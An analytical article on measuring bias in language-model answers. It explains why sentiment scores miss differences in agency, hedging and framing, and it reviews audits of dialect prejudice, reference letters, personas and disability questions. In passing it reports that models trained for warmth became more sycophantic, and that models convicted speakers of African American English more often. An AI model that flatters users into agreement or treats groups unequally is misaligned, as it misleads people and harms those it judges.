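VADER, for example, rounds its score to four decimal places, so it can produce at most 20,001 scores between -1 and 1. A sentence with four blanks and 20 possible words for each blank has 160,000 versions, so many of them must share a score. If VADER has no rating or rule for any of these words, all 160,000 versions get the same score.

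A tool like VADER always gives the same text the same score, so two answers with different scores can't be identical. But answers with different content can still get the same score.

Like sentiment, any other single number that describes a text, such as its length or reading level, can stay the same while the meaning changes. A semantic score starts from hundreds or thousands of numbers for each answer, so a change in any of them can increase the distance between two answers.

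However, the argument shows only that content can change while tone stays the same, not that this is likely. Two texts picked at random from the internet would usually differ in both.

### How much tone should change when meaning does

Embeddings make it possible to put the argument more precisely. Let u and v be the embeddings of two answers, scaled to length 1, and let D be their cosine distance. Suppose that the sentiment score s is a smooth function of the embedding, so that texts with similar embeddings get similar scores. Then there is some constant L for which

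|s(u) − s(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ = L√(2D)

L is the fastest rate at which the sentiment score can change as the embedding moves, so a small semantic distance limits the difference in tone. If L is 1, two answers with a cosine distance of 0.005 can differ in sentiment by at most 0.10, and two with a distance of 0.05 by at most 0.32. A larger distance raises the limit, to 1 at a distance of 0.5, but the actual difference could still be zero.

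In the simplest case, sentiment depends only on a text's position along one direction in the embedding space, the sentiment axis. Moving at right angles to that axis changes the embedding but not the sentiment. A space of d dimensions has d − 1 independent directions of this kind.

Suppose the change from one answer to another is a shift of length r in a random direction. The squared length, r², is the sum of the squared movements along all d axes. No axis is favoured, so each accounts for r²/d on average. In the 384-number embeddings that small encoders often produce, the sentiment axis therefore accounts for an average of 1/384 of the squared length, or 0.26%. The typical movement along it is the square root of that share, about 5% of the total length. For a cosine distance of 0.05, the shift has a length of 0.32 and the typical movement along the sentiment axis is only 0.016.

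That figure makes the change in tone look smaller than it is. If embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, texts differ little along any single axis, and their positions on the sentiment axis have a standard deviation of 1/√384, or about 0.051. A movement of 0.016 is then about a third of a standard deviation. Relative to its normal variation, tone would change as much as anything else. The 1/384 figure explains why tone contributes almost nothing to a semantic distance, but not why a model's tone would hold steady while its content changed.

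### Osgood's three dimensions of connotation

Changes of framing also follow some dimensions of meaning more than others. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and others asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, a method called the semantic differential. Three dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation explained the most, and it is close to what a sentiment tool measures. A new frame that changes an answer's connotations should therefore often change its tone too.

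Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in the embeddings that language models use for single words. They built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Three underlying dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated, three dimensions would account for about 11%.

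The researchers then moved some of the embeddings and asked the models about the words. Pushing "winter" towards "beautiful" also made a model more likely to call winter kind. Moving a word along one scale generally had a larger side effect on another when the two scales' directions were more alike. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this work from word embeddings to the later layers of Llama and Qwen models, and reports a clear semantic structure there too.

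These studies examined single words rather than whole answers, but they suggest that a random shift is a poor model of reframing. If a change of frame has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the sentiment axis, 9% of its squared length falls on that axis, about 35 times the random share. The objection is especially strong for descriptions of people, where Sheng and colleagues found that sentiment and regard nearly coincide.

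A text can vary on Osgood's other two dimensions, potency and activity, without becoming any more or less pleasant. It can make someone seem strong or weak, active or passive. For example, a model explaining a company merger might tell one employee, "You can guide your colleagues through the change," and another, "Your colleagues can guide you through the change." Both sentences are encouraging and use almost the same words, but only the first presents the reader as a leader. The sentences differ in agency, meaning how far a text presents someone as acting and deciding rather than receiving or supporting. In Osgood's terms, this is mostly a difference in potency and activity, which a sentiment score does not measure.

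A text can portray someone as less powerful without a change in tone, but only up to a point. Words for a severe lack of power, such as "helpless", are also unpleasant, so a large loss of agency will often lower the tone.

Connotation is also only part of framing. "Manager" and "landlord" refer to different people, whatever their connotations, and so do "builders" and "residents" in the flood example. Changing who a text refers to doesn't necessarily change its tone.

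### Word lists are not smooth

The limit on differences in tone assumed a smooth sentiment score, but VADER's score is not smooth. Words with opposite ratings, such as "good" and "bad", can have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) describes this as a well-known problem with older word embeddings and tests whether newer models avoid it. In Pythia, one of these newer models, antonyms were slightly easier to tell from synonyms at the first layer, but the difference disappeared in later layers.

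Changing a single word can make the limit almost useless. Changing "Good" to "Bad" in the jobs answer produced a word distance of 0.07 and changed VADER's score by 0.98. The inequality allows this only if L is at least 2.7. With L at 2.7, two answers with a distance of 0.05 could differ in sentiment by 0.85, almost half of VADER's scale.

So an auditor who uses VADER can't infer from a small semantic distance that two texts have a similar tone. The argument still holds for large distances, which can occur with or without a change in tone.

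### How training could level the tone

Geometry doesn't explain why a model would keep its tone steady across users, but the way companies make assistants might. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In preference training, people or other models then compare pairs of answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

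If raters prefer a warm and respectful answer no matter who is asking, preference training should make the tone of all answers more similar. It puts less pressure on content to be uniform, because a news story can have several reasonable explanations and raters may like an answer that seems relevant to the reader. The emphasis, causes and advice in answers could therefore still vary.

This account is right only if preference training makes tone more positive, does so for every group, reduces the differences in tone between groups, and has less effect on differences in content. The evidence is much stronger for the first two requirements than for the last two.

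*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, supports both of them. Preference training made the company's models express much more positive sentiment towards all the groups tested, but it was unclear whether the bias between groups had changed. Adding the same amount to every group's score leaves the differences between groups unchanged. However, a general rise could make those differences look smaller in VADER, whose scores bunch together near 1.

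*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) examined how 77 models continued sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced text that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with instruction or preference training did so. This fits the idea that training evens out the attitudes models express towards groups, but it doesn't isolate preference training as the cause, because models from different developers also differ in their data and size.

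Positive bias may also extend beyond wording to predictions. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024) asked models to forecast how conversations would end. GPT-4 underestimated the probability of bad emotional outcomes, such as personal attacks, by about 11% on average, and Llama-2-chat 70B by about 6%. The paper hypothesizes that preference training is responsible, since human raters presumably dislike such outcomes.

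Other evidence suggests that developers can't adjust tone without affecting content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models to give warmer answers. The instructions for making an answer warmer called for empathy, reassurance and a friendly style, but required all factual details to stay the same. Even so, the resulting models were less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. This result doesn't show that the effect on content differs between groups.

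### Replies to emotionally worded questions

In one study, GPT-4's tone seemed not to drop even when the user was negative. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, wrote 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions. The neutral version of one was "Does coffee improve concentration?" The positive version called the effect obvious, and the negative version called it dubious. GPT-4 answered each version once and then rated its own answer as positive, neutral or negative.

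| Tone of the question | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
| Neutral | 15.4% | 73.1% | 11.5% |
| Negative | 34.6% | 53.8% | 11.5% |

Negative questions produced more than twice as many positive answers as neutral questions did, and no more negative answers. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and concludes that GPT-4 shifts into a comforting mode when a user is negative.

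However, the ratings measure something closer to stance, not emotional tone. Bardol asked GPT-4 whether its answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question, so a gentle "no" would count as negative. The negative questions also ended with phrases such as "Don't you think so?", so an affirmative answer could mean that the model agreed with the user's doubts. The increase in positive answers might then reflect agreement rather than comfort.

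Some of the published numbers also conflict. The text gives 21 negative answers in total, but the percentages in the table work out to 13. Bardol also reports that the effect of tone disappears on sensitive topics, but in the figures for those topics, 67% of answers to negative questions are negative, compared with none of the answers to positive questions.

The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4's tone stays level. It provides no direct evidence that preference training is the reason, because Bardol didn't test a version of the model without that training.

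### The instructions in the news audit

Developers and auditors can also influence tone with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Haque and colleagues used a system prompt that presented the model as an expert on how news affects demographic groups. They asked for the impact in "short, clear, and empathetic terms" and told the model to avoid generic statements. If a story didn't affect the user's group, they wanted the model to explain why "in a respectful manner".

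These instructions call for the same tone for everyone and different content for each group, which is very close to the pattern the audit found. A model that followed them well would produce that pattern regardless of its preference training. Even the remarks about the Houston Texans game, which linked an American football comeback to rural grit and Hispanic communities, look less surprising from a model that was instructed to be specific about each group.

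None of the audit's controls removed or changed the system prompt, so its effect is unknown. An instruction to be empathetic could have made the model's tone more evenly warm across groups, which would help explain why identity added so little to the variation in sentiment, but this is an inference.

### Overt and covert prejudice

Researchers who study prejudice similarly distinguish overt (or explicit) bias from covert (or implicit) bias. Training seems to change what models express about a group when a prompt names it, but to have less effect on associations that appear only indirectly.

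Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 versions of five language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standardized American English, along with unmatched tweets in both dialects. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. For matched tweets, the association between an adjective x and African American English is the average over all pairs of

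log [p(x | African American English) / p(x | Standardized American English)]

A positive score means the adjective is more likely after African American English. The prompts never mentioned race, but the researchers named it in a separate test of overt bias.

GPT-4's top overt associations with African Americans included "intelligent" and "brilliant", while its top covert ones included "suspicious" and "ignorant". To examine the effect of training with human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received it. The table gives the average favourability of each model's top five adjectives on a scale from -2 to 2.

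| Kind of association | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | -0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | -1.15 | -1.03 |

The overt improvement was statistically significant, but the covert change was not. The covert associations also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of the standard dialect.

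GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-3 in more than human feedback, so this comparison can't show exactly what caused the change. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a more controlled test by applying preference training to Llama 3 8B and Mistral. They tried three training methods on Llama, as well as longer training and other sets of preference data. Overt associations were easier to shift than covert ones, which barely changed.

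Their results differ from Hofmann and colleagues' in some respects. All their models still had unfavourable overt associations with African Americans. Covertly, Llama associated African American English with both very negative and very positive traits, rather than only negative ones. They also trained their models less than a company would, and most of the preference data did not target dialect. When they trained two models on preference data translated wholly or partly into African American English, the same general pattern of bias persisted. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more training, showed less of the original covert pattern but associated most traits, good and bad, with the standard dialect.

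Preference training could even reinforce a covert bias if the reward model, which scores the answers, has the same bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which reward models often scored texts in African American English lower than other texts.

### Equal sentiment, biased associations

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed tone more directly in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* by also measuring sentiment. GPT-4 wrote texts about different groups from a standard set of openings. The average sentiment was 0.24 for African Americans and 0.25 for European Americans, and 0.34 for women and 0.29 for men. Individual texts varied much more than these averages. The gaps for religion were larger, with 0.27 for Judaism and 0.09 for atheism, but the researchers considered the results similar overall.

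They then gave eight models a word association test covering 21 stereotypes. A model might have to write "Julia" or "Ben" next to each word in a list about family and careers. The bias score is the share of Julia's words that are about family, plus the share of Ben's that are about careers, minus 1. If Julia gets six family words and two career words, and Ben gets one family word and five career words, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58. The maximum is 1, and 0 means no bias.

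In the main study, the models showed stereotypical bias on most tests. GPT-4 scored 0.76 for gender and careers. It scored 0.998 when it had to assign pleasant and unpleasant words to "white" or "black", which means it made the stereotypical choice almost every time.

The test for race has a serious weakness because "black" and "white" have positive and negative associations that are not about people, as in "a black day". When names of African origin replaced the colour words, GPT-4's score was 0.32 in a pilot study and almost exactly zero in the main one.

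A forced choice between two groups may also reveal more bias than an ordinary conversation would. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it considered one person at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for dialect. Each prompt in a counterfactual bias audit normally presents only one identity, so large biases in a forced choice don't imply large differences between the model's answers to those prompts.

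### Covert bias in newer models

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word association test with 15 of the stereotypes on models current in 2025. The average score was 0.49 without reasoning and 0.30 when the models reasoned through intermediate steps before answering.

The reduction varied by company. Scores fell from 0.41 to 0.13 for OpenAI's models and from 0.59 to 0.18 for Anthropic's, but hardly changed for Google's or Meta's. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The Anthropic comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because it used the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off.

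Current methods can therefore reduce covert bias. The stereotype linking race and guilt, which is widely known to be harmful, weakened the most, while the one about skin tone hardly changed. Perhaps reasoning lets a model recognise a stereotype it was trained to avoid, though Apsel and Jones didn't test this directly.

Dialect bias has also persisted, but some of the measured effects are small. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with statements from possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English made negative adjectives 0.18 standard deviations more likely than the standard dialect did. This effect was only modestly larger than the change in scores when statements differed only in something trivial, such as liking red or blue.

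Unfamiliar language may account for part of the effect. Statements in Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely as descriptions of a roommate, which doesn't look like a consistent stereotype. Nigerian Pidgin and African American English were also much harder for the models to predict than the standard dialect.

### What the parallel leaves out

The distinction between overt and covert bias differs from the one between tone and framing. Hofmann and colleagues measured both kinds of bias by how favourable the associated adjectives were, so the covert bias they found is a difference in evaluation. Their results suggest that training changes a model's behaviour when race is obvious and has less effect elsewhere, but they don't show that training leaves framing free to vary.

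Haque and colleagues' prompts stated the user's identity openly, and training should affect tone most in such prompts. If the parallel holds, tone might differ more between groups when users write in a stigmatised dialect instead.

None of these studies tested whether preference training reduces differences in tone between users more than differences in framing. An experiment could test this with a base model and its preference-trained version, each with and without an instruction to be empathetic. Researchers would give all four set-ups the same counterfactual prompts and compare the sentiment and framing disparities with each set-up's noise floor. If preference training levels the tone, the sentiment disparity should fall much more than the framing disparity. If the base model already shows the same gap between the two disparities without the instruction, the way auditors measure tone and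 content may be enough to explain the gap.

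## Other audits: where tone scores miss differences and where they find them

In the news audit, nobody knew in advance how much the answers should differ, so a small difference in tone scores could mean either that the tone was steady or that the scores had missed a difference. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by planting differences between answers and checking which measures detected them. Other researchers have scored agency, hedging or accuracy alongside sentiment, and some also found clear differences in tone.

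### Planted differences that sentiment scores missed

Xu and colleagues used the planted differences to compare existing measures of bias with their own method, FiSCo (short for Fine-grained Semantic Comparison). FiSCo compares answers claim by claim:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A model checks every claim against the other answer, which may support it (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral).
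3. The auditor combines the labels from both directions into a similarity score.
4. A statistical test compares the similarity of answers from different groups with that of answers from the same group.

The similarity of two answers is

S = (αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C)

Here E, N and C are the numbers of supported, neutral and contradicted claims, and α, β and γ are weights that the auditor chooses. Xu and colleagues start with α at 1 and the other two at 0, so S is the share of claims that the other answer supports. Suppose each of the two answers about jobs contains one claim about hiring and one piece of advice. If only the hiring claims are supported by the other answer, S is 2/4, or 0.50, whereas the similarity by word count was 0.80. With these weights, an answer that contradicts another scores no lower than one that covers different points.

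The test in the last step is Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of similarities to vary by different amounts:

t = (mean between groups − mean within groups) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

The σ² terms are the variances of the two sets, and the N terms are the numbers of pairs. With ten answers in each group, there are 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them. If the average similarity were 0.50 between groups and 0.56 within them, and both sets had a standard deviation of 0.20, t would be -2.1, just enough to count as a difference at the usual 5% level.

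The planted differences came from GPT-4o, which wrote three sets of ten answers to each question. Two sets were for the same persona and the third was for a different one. A good measure should show no difference between the first two sets but distinguish both from the third. The table shows how often each measure was right, averaged over tests for gender, age and race.

| Measure | Different personas | Same persona | Overall |
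|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 3% | 100% | 51% |
| Regard | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Sentiment gap between paired answers | 40% | 52% | 50% |
| Distribution of sentiment scores | 29% | 93% | 61% |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 48% | 80% | 65% |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 63% | 69% | 67% |
| FiSCo | 75% | 65% | 70% |

The overall score is the average of the other two columns, so a measure that gives the same result every time scores 50%. The toxicity score gave the same result almost every time, because hardly any of the answers contained anything offensive. Regard and the simple sentiment gap were no better than guessing. The sentiment gap may have done slightly worse, since its published overall score for gender is 56% but the two columns average 46%.

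Huang and colleagues' measure, which compares whole distributions of sentiment scores, detected 29% of the planted differences and raised false alarms in only 7% of the same-persona comparisons. So GPT-4o's tone did sometimes change with the persona, but an auditor who relied on this measure would have missed about seven in ten of the planted differences.

FiSCo found far more of the differences, but it falsely flagged a difference in about 35% of the same-persona comparisons, when a test at the 5% level should do so in about 5%. A likely reason is that Welch's test treats the 190 similarities as independent, although they come from only 20 answers and one unusual answer affects 19 similarities.

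When Xu and colleagues applied FiSCo to nine real models, it flagged between 5% of prompts (Claude 3 Sonnet, for gender) and 37% (Mistral 7B, for race). Of the 27 figures they report, only the 37% is above the false-alarm rate from the planted test. The false-alarm rate may have been lower for these models, because the researchers used different prompts and settings that reduce random variation. Even so, the figures don't show what share of the prompts produced biased answers.

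The planted differences were also not examples of bias. In the one pair of personas that the paper describes, the woman was a recent graduate with excellent marks and the man was a middle-aged professional with more than ten years of experience. Good career advice for these two people should differ, whatever their gender. The test therefore shows only which measures detect a change in content. It may also have been easier than a real audit, in which only a name or label changes.

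A separate test against human judgement supports comparing claims. Annotators read a reference answer and two others, and chose which of the two was closer to it in meaning. FiSCo's similarity score matched their choice in 80% of cases, the best encoder in 77%, and TF-IDF, the main content measure in the news audit, in only 62%. The annotators often disagreed at first (their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no measure could have scored close to 100%.

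One pair of sentences shows what a claim-based score can detect. In the first, a software engineer plans "to enhance her skills" with a master's degree in computer science. In the second, a mechanical engineer hopes "to improve his qualifications" with a master's degree in engineering management. Both sentences are approving, and their similarity was 0.95 on BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, but 0.27 on FiSCo. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as bias, with the woman portrayed as needing more technical training and the man as ready to lead. That may be right, but the two engineers also have different jobs, which alone would lower the score.

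### Reference letters: similar praise, different roles

The clearest evidence that favourable texts can give people different roles comes from older models. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, write reference letters. When they asked ChatGPT for letters about two students at the same university, it described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader". Both descriptions are favourable, but they suggest different jobs.

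For the main experiment, Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and swapped names and genders, so that the same career appeared once as a man's and once as a woman's. From these, ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca produced 4,228. They measured agency with a classifier that labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, where communal sentences are about helping others, getting on with them or accepting their direction. A letter's agency score is its share of agentic sentences. Earlier research they cite on letters written by people suggests that readers find agentic candidates more employable.

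They also measured formality and tone, with tone defined as the share of sentences that a sentiment classifier labelled positive. The table gives the t-values for the gap between men's and women's letters. Positive values mean men's letters scored higher. The effect sizes are the same gaps in standard deviations, calculated from the t-values assuming each model wrote equal numbers of letters for men and women.

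| Measure | ChatGPT, t | ChatGPT, effect size | Alpaca, t | Alpaca, effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Formality | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |

Alpaca fits the pattern of the news audit, with a clear gap in agency and no significant gap in positivity. ChatGPT fits it much less well, because its letters were both more agentic and more positive about men, with a gap in positivity a little over half the size of the gap in agency. An auditor who measured only sentiment would have found a bias in ChatGPT and probably missed the one in Alpaca, although the gap in agency was almost the same size in both models.

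All of these effects are small by the usual standards, and the measurement tools may produce part of each one. The letters contain "he" and "she", which can affect a classifier's scores. The agency classifier was also trained on examples that ChatGPT wrote, so its scores may reflect how ChatGPT describes leadership. But the letters in each pair described the same career, and phrases like "natural leader" probably came from the letters themselves, not the classifier.

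Wan and colleagues also argue that the models' inventions make the bias worse, because in women's letters the sentences in which ChatGPT went beyond the biography were less agentic than the letters as a whole. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test results suggest that the invented sentences in men's letters were less agentic too. A one-sided test of whether they were more agentic gave a p-value of 1.00. ChatGPT may simply have padded everyone's letters with remarks about being pleasant to work with.

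### Personas with positive stereotypes

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) examined how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people. They used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" to get 2,700 short self-descriptions covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then looked for words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for White people or men, whom English texts tend to treat as the default.

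The descriptions were very flattering, with average VADER scores of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. None of the distinguishing words the researchers list has a negative rating. Yet the words for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise can do harm. For example, they cite research linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health.

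The positive wording also kept a more direct test from detecting stereotypes. The researchers counted words from an existing list of stereotypes about Black people, which includes both "athletic" and "violent". People given the same prompts used a broad range of these words in their descriptions, but the models used only the ones that weren't negative. A search for insulting words would therefore have found nothing in the models' descriptions.

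A simple classifier could tell which group a description was about with an accuracy of 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-3.5, even after the researchers had removed explicit references to race and gender. The content therefore differed between groups, but much of the difference may not be stereotyping. People who describe their own appearance often mention hair or skin colour, and a classifier could label many descriptions correctly from words like "blonde" and "braids".

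Cheng and colleagues show that stereotypes can appear in texts that are positive on average. They don't report a comparison of VADER scores between groups, so we can't conclude from their study that the tone was equal. A comparison might not have revealed much, because VADER scores around 0.93 barely rise with further praise.

### Climate messages for men and women

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) later tested for unequal roles in persuasive texts. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large) wrote messages of about 50 words urging people to support either clean energy or fossil fuels. Each prompt specified the reader's gender, age group and US region, and a theme such as patriotism or the economy. In the main experiment, each model wrote 440 messages, half for women and half for men.

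Islam scored three features of each message:

agency = (H − L) / (H + L)

certainty = (C − D) / (C + D)

imperatives = 0.1 × number of commands

H and L are the numbers of high-agency and low-agency verbs. C is the number of words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", and D is the number of hedges, such as "might" and "could". The agency and certainty scores range from -1 to 1. Islam calls the sum of the three scores the Persuasion Bias Index.

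The table gives the averages for certainty and for the index.

| Model | Certainty, women | Certainty, men | Index, women | Index, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -0.19 | -0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | -0.32 | -0.18 | -0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large | -0.26 | -0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All three models used significantly more certain language when they wrote for men, by about 0.3 standard deviations. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also scored significantly higher on the index when they wrote for men, but Mistral Large did not. The other two features were less consistent. Only GPT-4o used significantly more agentic verbs for men, and Mistral Large gave women significantly more commands. Llama 3.3 used so few of the listed verbs that Islam could calculate an agency score for only 70 of its 440 messages.

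The certainty score has a flaw that could explain part of the gap. Islam's list of hedges includes "can", which often expresses ability instead of doubt. One GPT-4o message to women included the phrase "we can champion renewable sources" and got the lowest possible certainty score. If the messages to women tend to describe what they can achieve together, the score would count this encouragement as hesitation. An auditor could check by removing "can" from the list and scoring the messages again.

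To check that the index wasn't just another sentiment score, Islam compared it with VADER. The correlation was at most 0.13 for any model, which makes a message's tone a very poor predictor of how forceful it is. Islam doesn't report average VADER scores by gender, so we can't tell whether men and women got messages with the same tone.

Islam used a classifier that gives each text a probability for 27 emotions and a neutral label. When the theme was support for climate policy, GPT-4o's messages to women scored higher for optimism than its messages to men (0.28 compared with 0.19) and lower for approval (0.37 compared with 0.46). When the theme was future generations, Llama 3.3's messages scored 0.31 for caring when written to women and 0.15 when written to men. Optimism, approval and caring are all positive, so a single sentiment score could easily stay the same when the tone shifts from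 one to another.

Islam didn't correct these results for the number of tests. With 28 labels, two themes and three models, there could have been 168 comparisons between men and women, and about eight would be significant by chance alone. Islam lists 25, so some of the emotional differences are probably real, but the p-values alone don't show which ones.

The prompts asked the models to target a particular audience. People who run advertising campaigns give such instructions, so the results are relevant to them. A chatbot may adapt its wording much less when a user's gender comes up only in passing.

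### Hedging and sentiment in career advice

The career audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues seems to be a counterexample, because one of its two models gave answers that differed across identities in tone but not in hedging. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B each answered 30 questions once for each of eight identities. The researchers scored sentiment with VADER and counted hedges using a list of 18 words and phrases.

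For each model and measure, the table shows the comparison with the largest reported effect size. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average difference between paired answers divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| Model and measure | Identities compared | Difference | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born women and younger US-born men | -0.33 | -0.50 | 0.012 |
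| GPT-4, sentiment | Older and younger US-born men | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.164 |
| Llama, hedging | Younger immigrant women and men | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.058 |
| Llama, sentiment | Older immigrant women and younger US-born men | -0.24 | -0.46 | 0.070 |

The only significant difference in sentiment was slightly smaller. Llama's answers to older immigrant women scored 0.20 lower than its answers to younger immigrant men (d = -0.39, p = 0.047). On these figures, GPT-4's advice differed between groups in confidence, and Llama's in warmth.

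But Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures, or 112 tests per model. If identity had no effect, about 5% of the tests, or five or six per model, would still be significant. Correcting for just the 28 comparisons on a single measure would lower the significance threshold to 0.0018, and all the reported p-values are well above that. The researchers left the p-values uncorrected because they regard the analysis as exploratory.

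The effect sizes lead to the same conclusion. With eight groups that differ only by chance, the highest and lowest averages should be about 2.85 standard errors apart. For 30 questions, that is an effect size of about 0.37 for the most extreme pair. Of the four largest effects in the table, 0.50 and 0.46 are above that figure, and 0.36 and 0.30 are below it.

The hedging result also rests on very few words. The paper reports the averages as hedges per 100 words, but they are all multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be if they were hedges per answer averaged over 30 answers. If so, GPT-4 used a total of 12 hedges in its answers to older US-born women and 22 in its answers to younger US-born men, a difference of one hedge, such as "might", for every three answers.

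This audit is therefore weak evidence that either model treats people differently, and it doesn't show that hedging varies more than tone. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues would need several answers per question to find out whether the pattern is more than noise. Hedging is still worth measuring because sentiment doesn't capture it. "Ask for a raise" and "You might perhaps ask for a raise" differ in confidence and could lead to different decisions, but neither contains praise or criticism.

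### Questions that mention a disability

A much larger audit, *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025), did find differences in tone. The researchers wrote 234 ordinary questions about subjects such as education, finance and travel, plus nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability, and gave them all to 21 models. One question was "How do I plan for an emergency fund?", and one of its other versions added "as a person with Speech Impairments".

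They scored the answers using VADER, the regard metric and a judge, a separate language model that rated relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Their main figure is the share of disability questions whose answer scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the ordinary version. Depending on the model, that share was 50% to 62% for VADER, 47% to 61% for regard and 23% to 57% for the judge.

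These percentages are hard to interpret because they count only the answers that got worse. If a model's scores moved up and down at random, nearly half of the answers could be worse, and no published figure shows how often a second answer to the same question scores worse than the first. A VADER figure of 50% may therefore mean very little.

Tests of the average scores are more informative, because rises and falls cancel out in an average. Panda and colleagues report significant drops in VADER scores, regard and the judge's quality rating for every model, so the answers did score lower on tone when a question mentioned a disability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the drop in quality was about twice as clear as the drop in tone, with a t-value of 19.7 on the judge's rating and 8.9 on VADER.

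The comparison between disabilities doesn't depend on knowing the chance level, since it should be similar for all of them.

| Disability | Worse VADER score | Worse regard | Worse judge rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67% | 61% | 42% |
| Mobility | 62% | 63% | 42% |
| Speech | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Vision | 52% | 61% | 37% |
| Learning | 49% | 59% | 37% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 44% | 47% | 37% |

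The gap between hearing (67%) and mental health (44%) on VADER is far too large to be chance, because each figure covers nearly 5,000 answers. Part of the gap could still come from VADER itself, which can count the name of a condition, or of the difficulties it causes, as negative even in a helpful sentence.

Panda and colleagues found no correlation between the three measures. VADER and regard ranked the six subject areas in exactly opposite order. Finance had the most answers with worse regard (63%) and the fewest with a worse VADER score (47%), while hospitality had the fewest with worse regard (50%) and the most with a worse VADER score (66%). An auditor using only VADER and one using only regard would therefore have given opposite advice about which subject needed attention. Across the nine types of disability, however, the two measures agreed moderately well.

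Some of the worst answers were fine in tone but recommended captions to people with visual impairments or screen readers to people with hearing impairments. A sentiment tool would score cheerful but useless advice like this the same as good advice. The judge caught such errors, and its ratings agreed closely with human annotators' ratings on a sample of answers. Larger models generally did better on the judge's ratings, but not on VADER or regard.

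However, the questions in each pair weren't equivalent. Someone who mentions a speech impairment is asking for something more specific, so a good answer should have different content. It may also need to discuss obstacles, which isn't unkind but lowers the sentiment score. A lower judge rating is better evidence of unfair treatment than a lower VADER score, although it could also mean that the question was harder.

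### When tone is likely to move

The subject of the question seems to matter. In the disability audit, the share of answers with a worse VADER score was 18 percentage points higher for hospitality than for finance. Travel advice is usually enthusiastic, so a paragraph about inaccessible hotels changes its tone a lot. Budgeting advice is less enthusiastic, so its tone has less room to drop. Career advice leaves even less room for a change of tone, because a model can encourage almost anyone to prepare well and ask for more responsibility.

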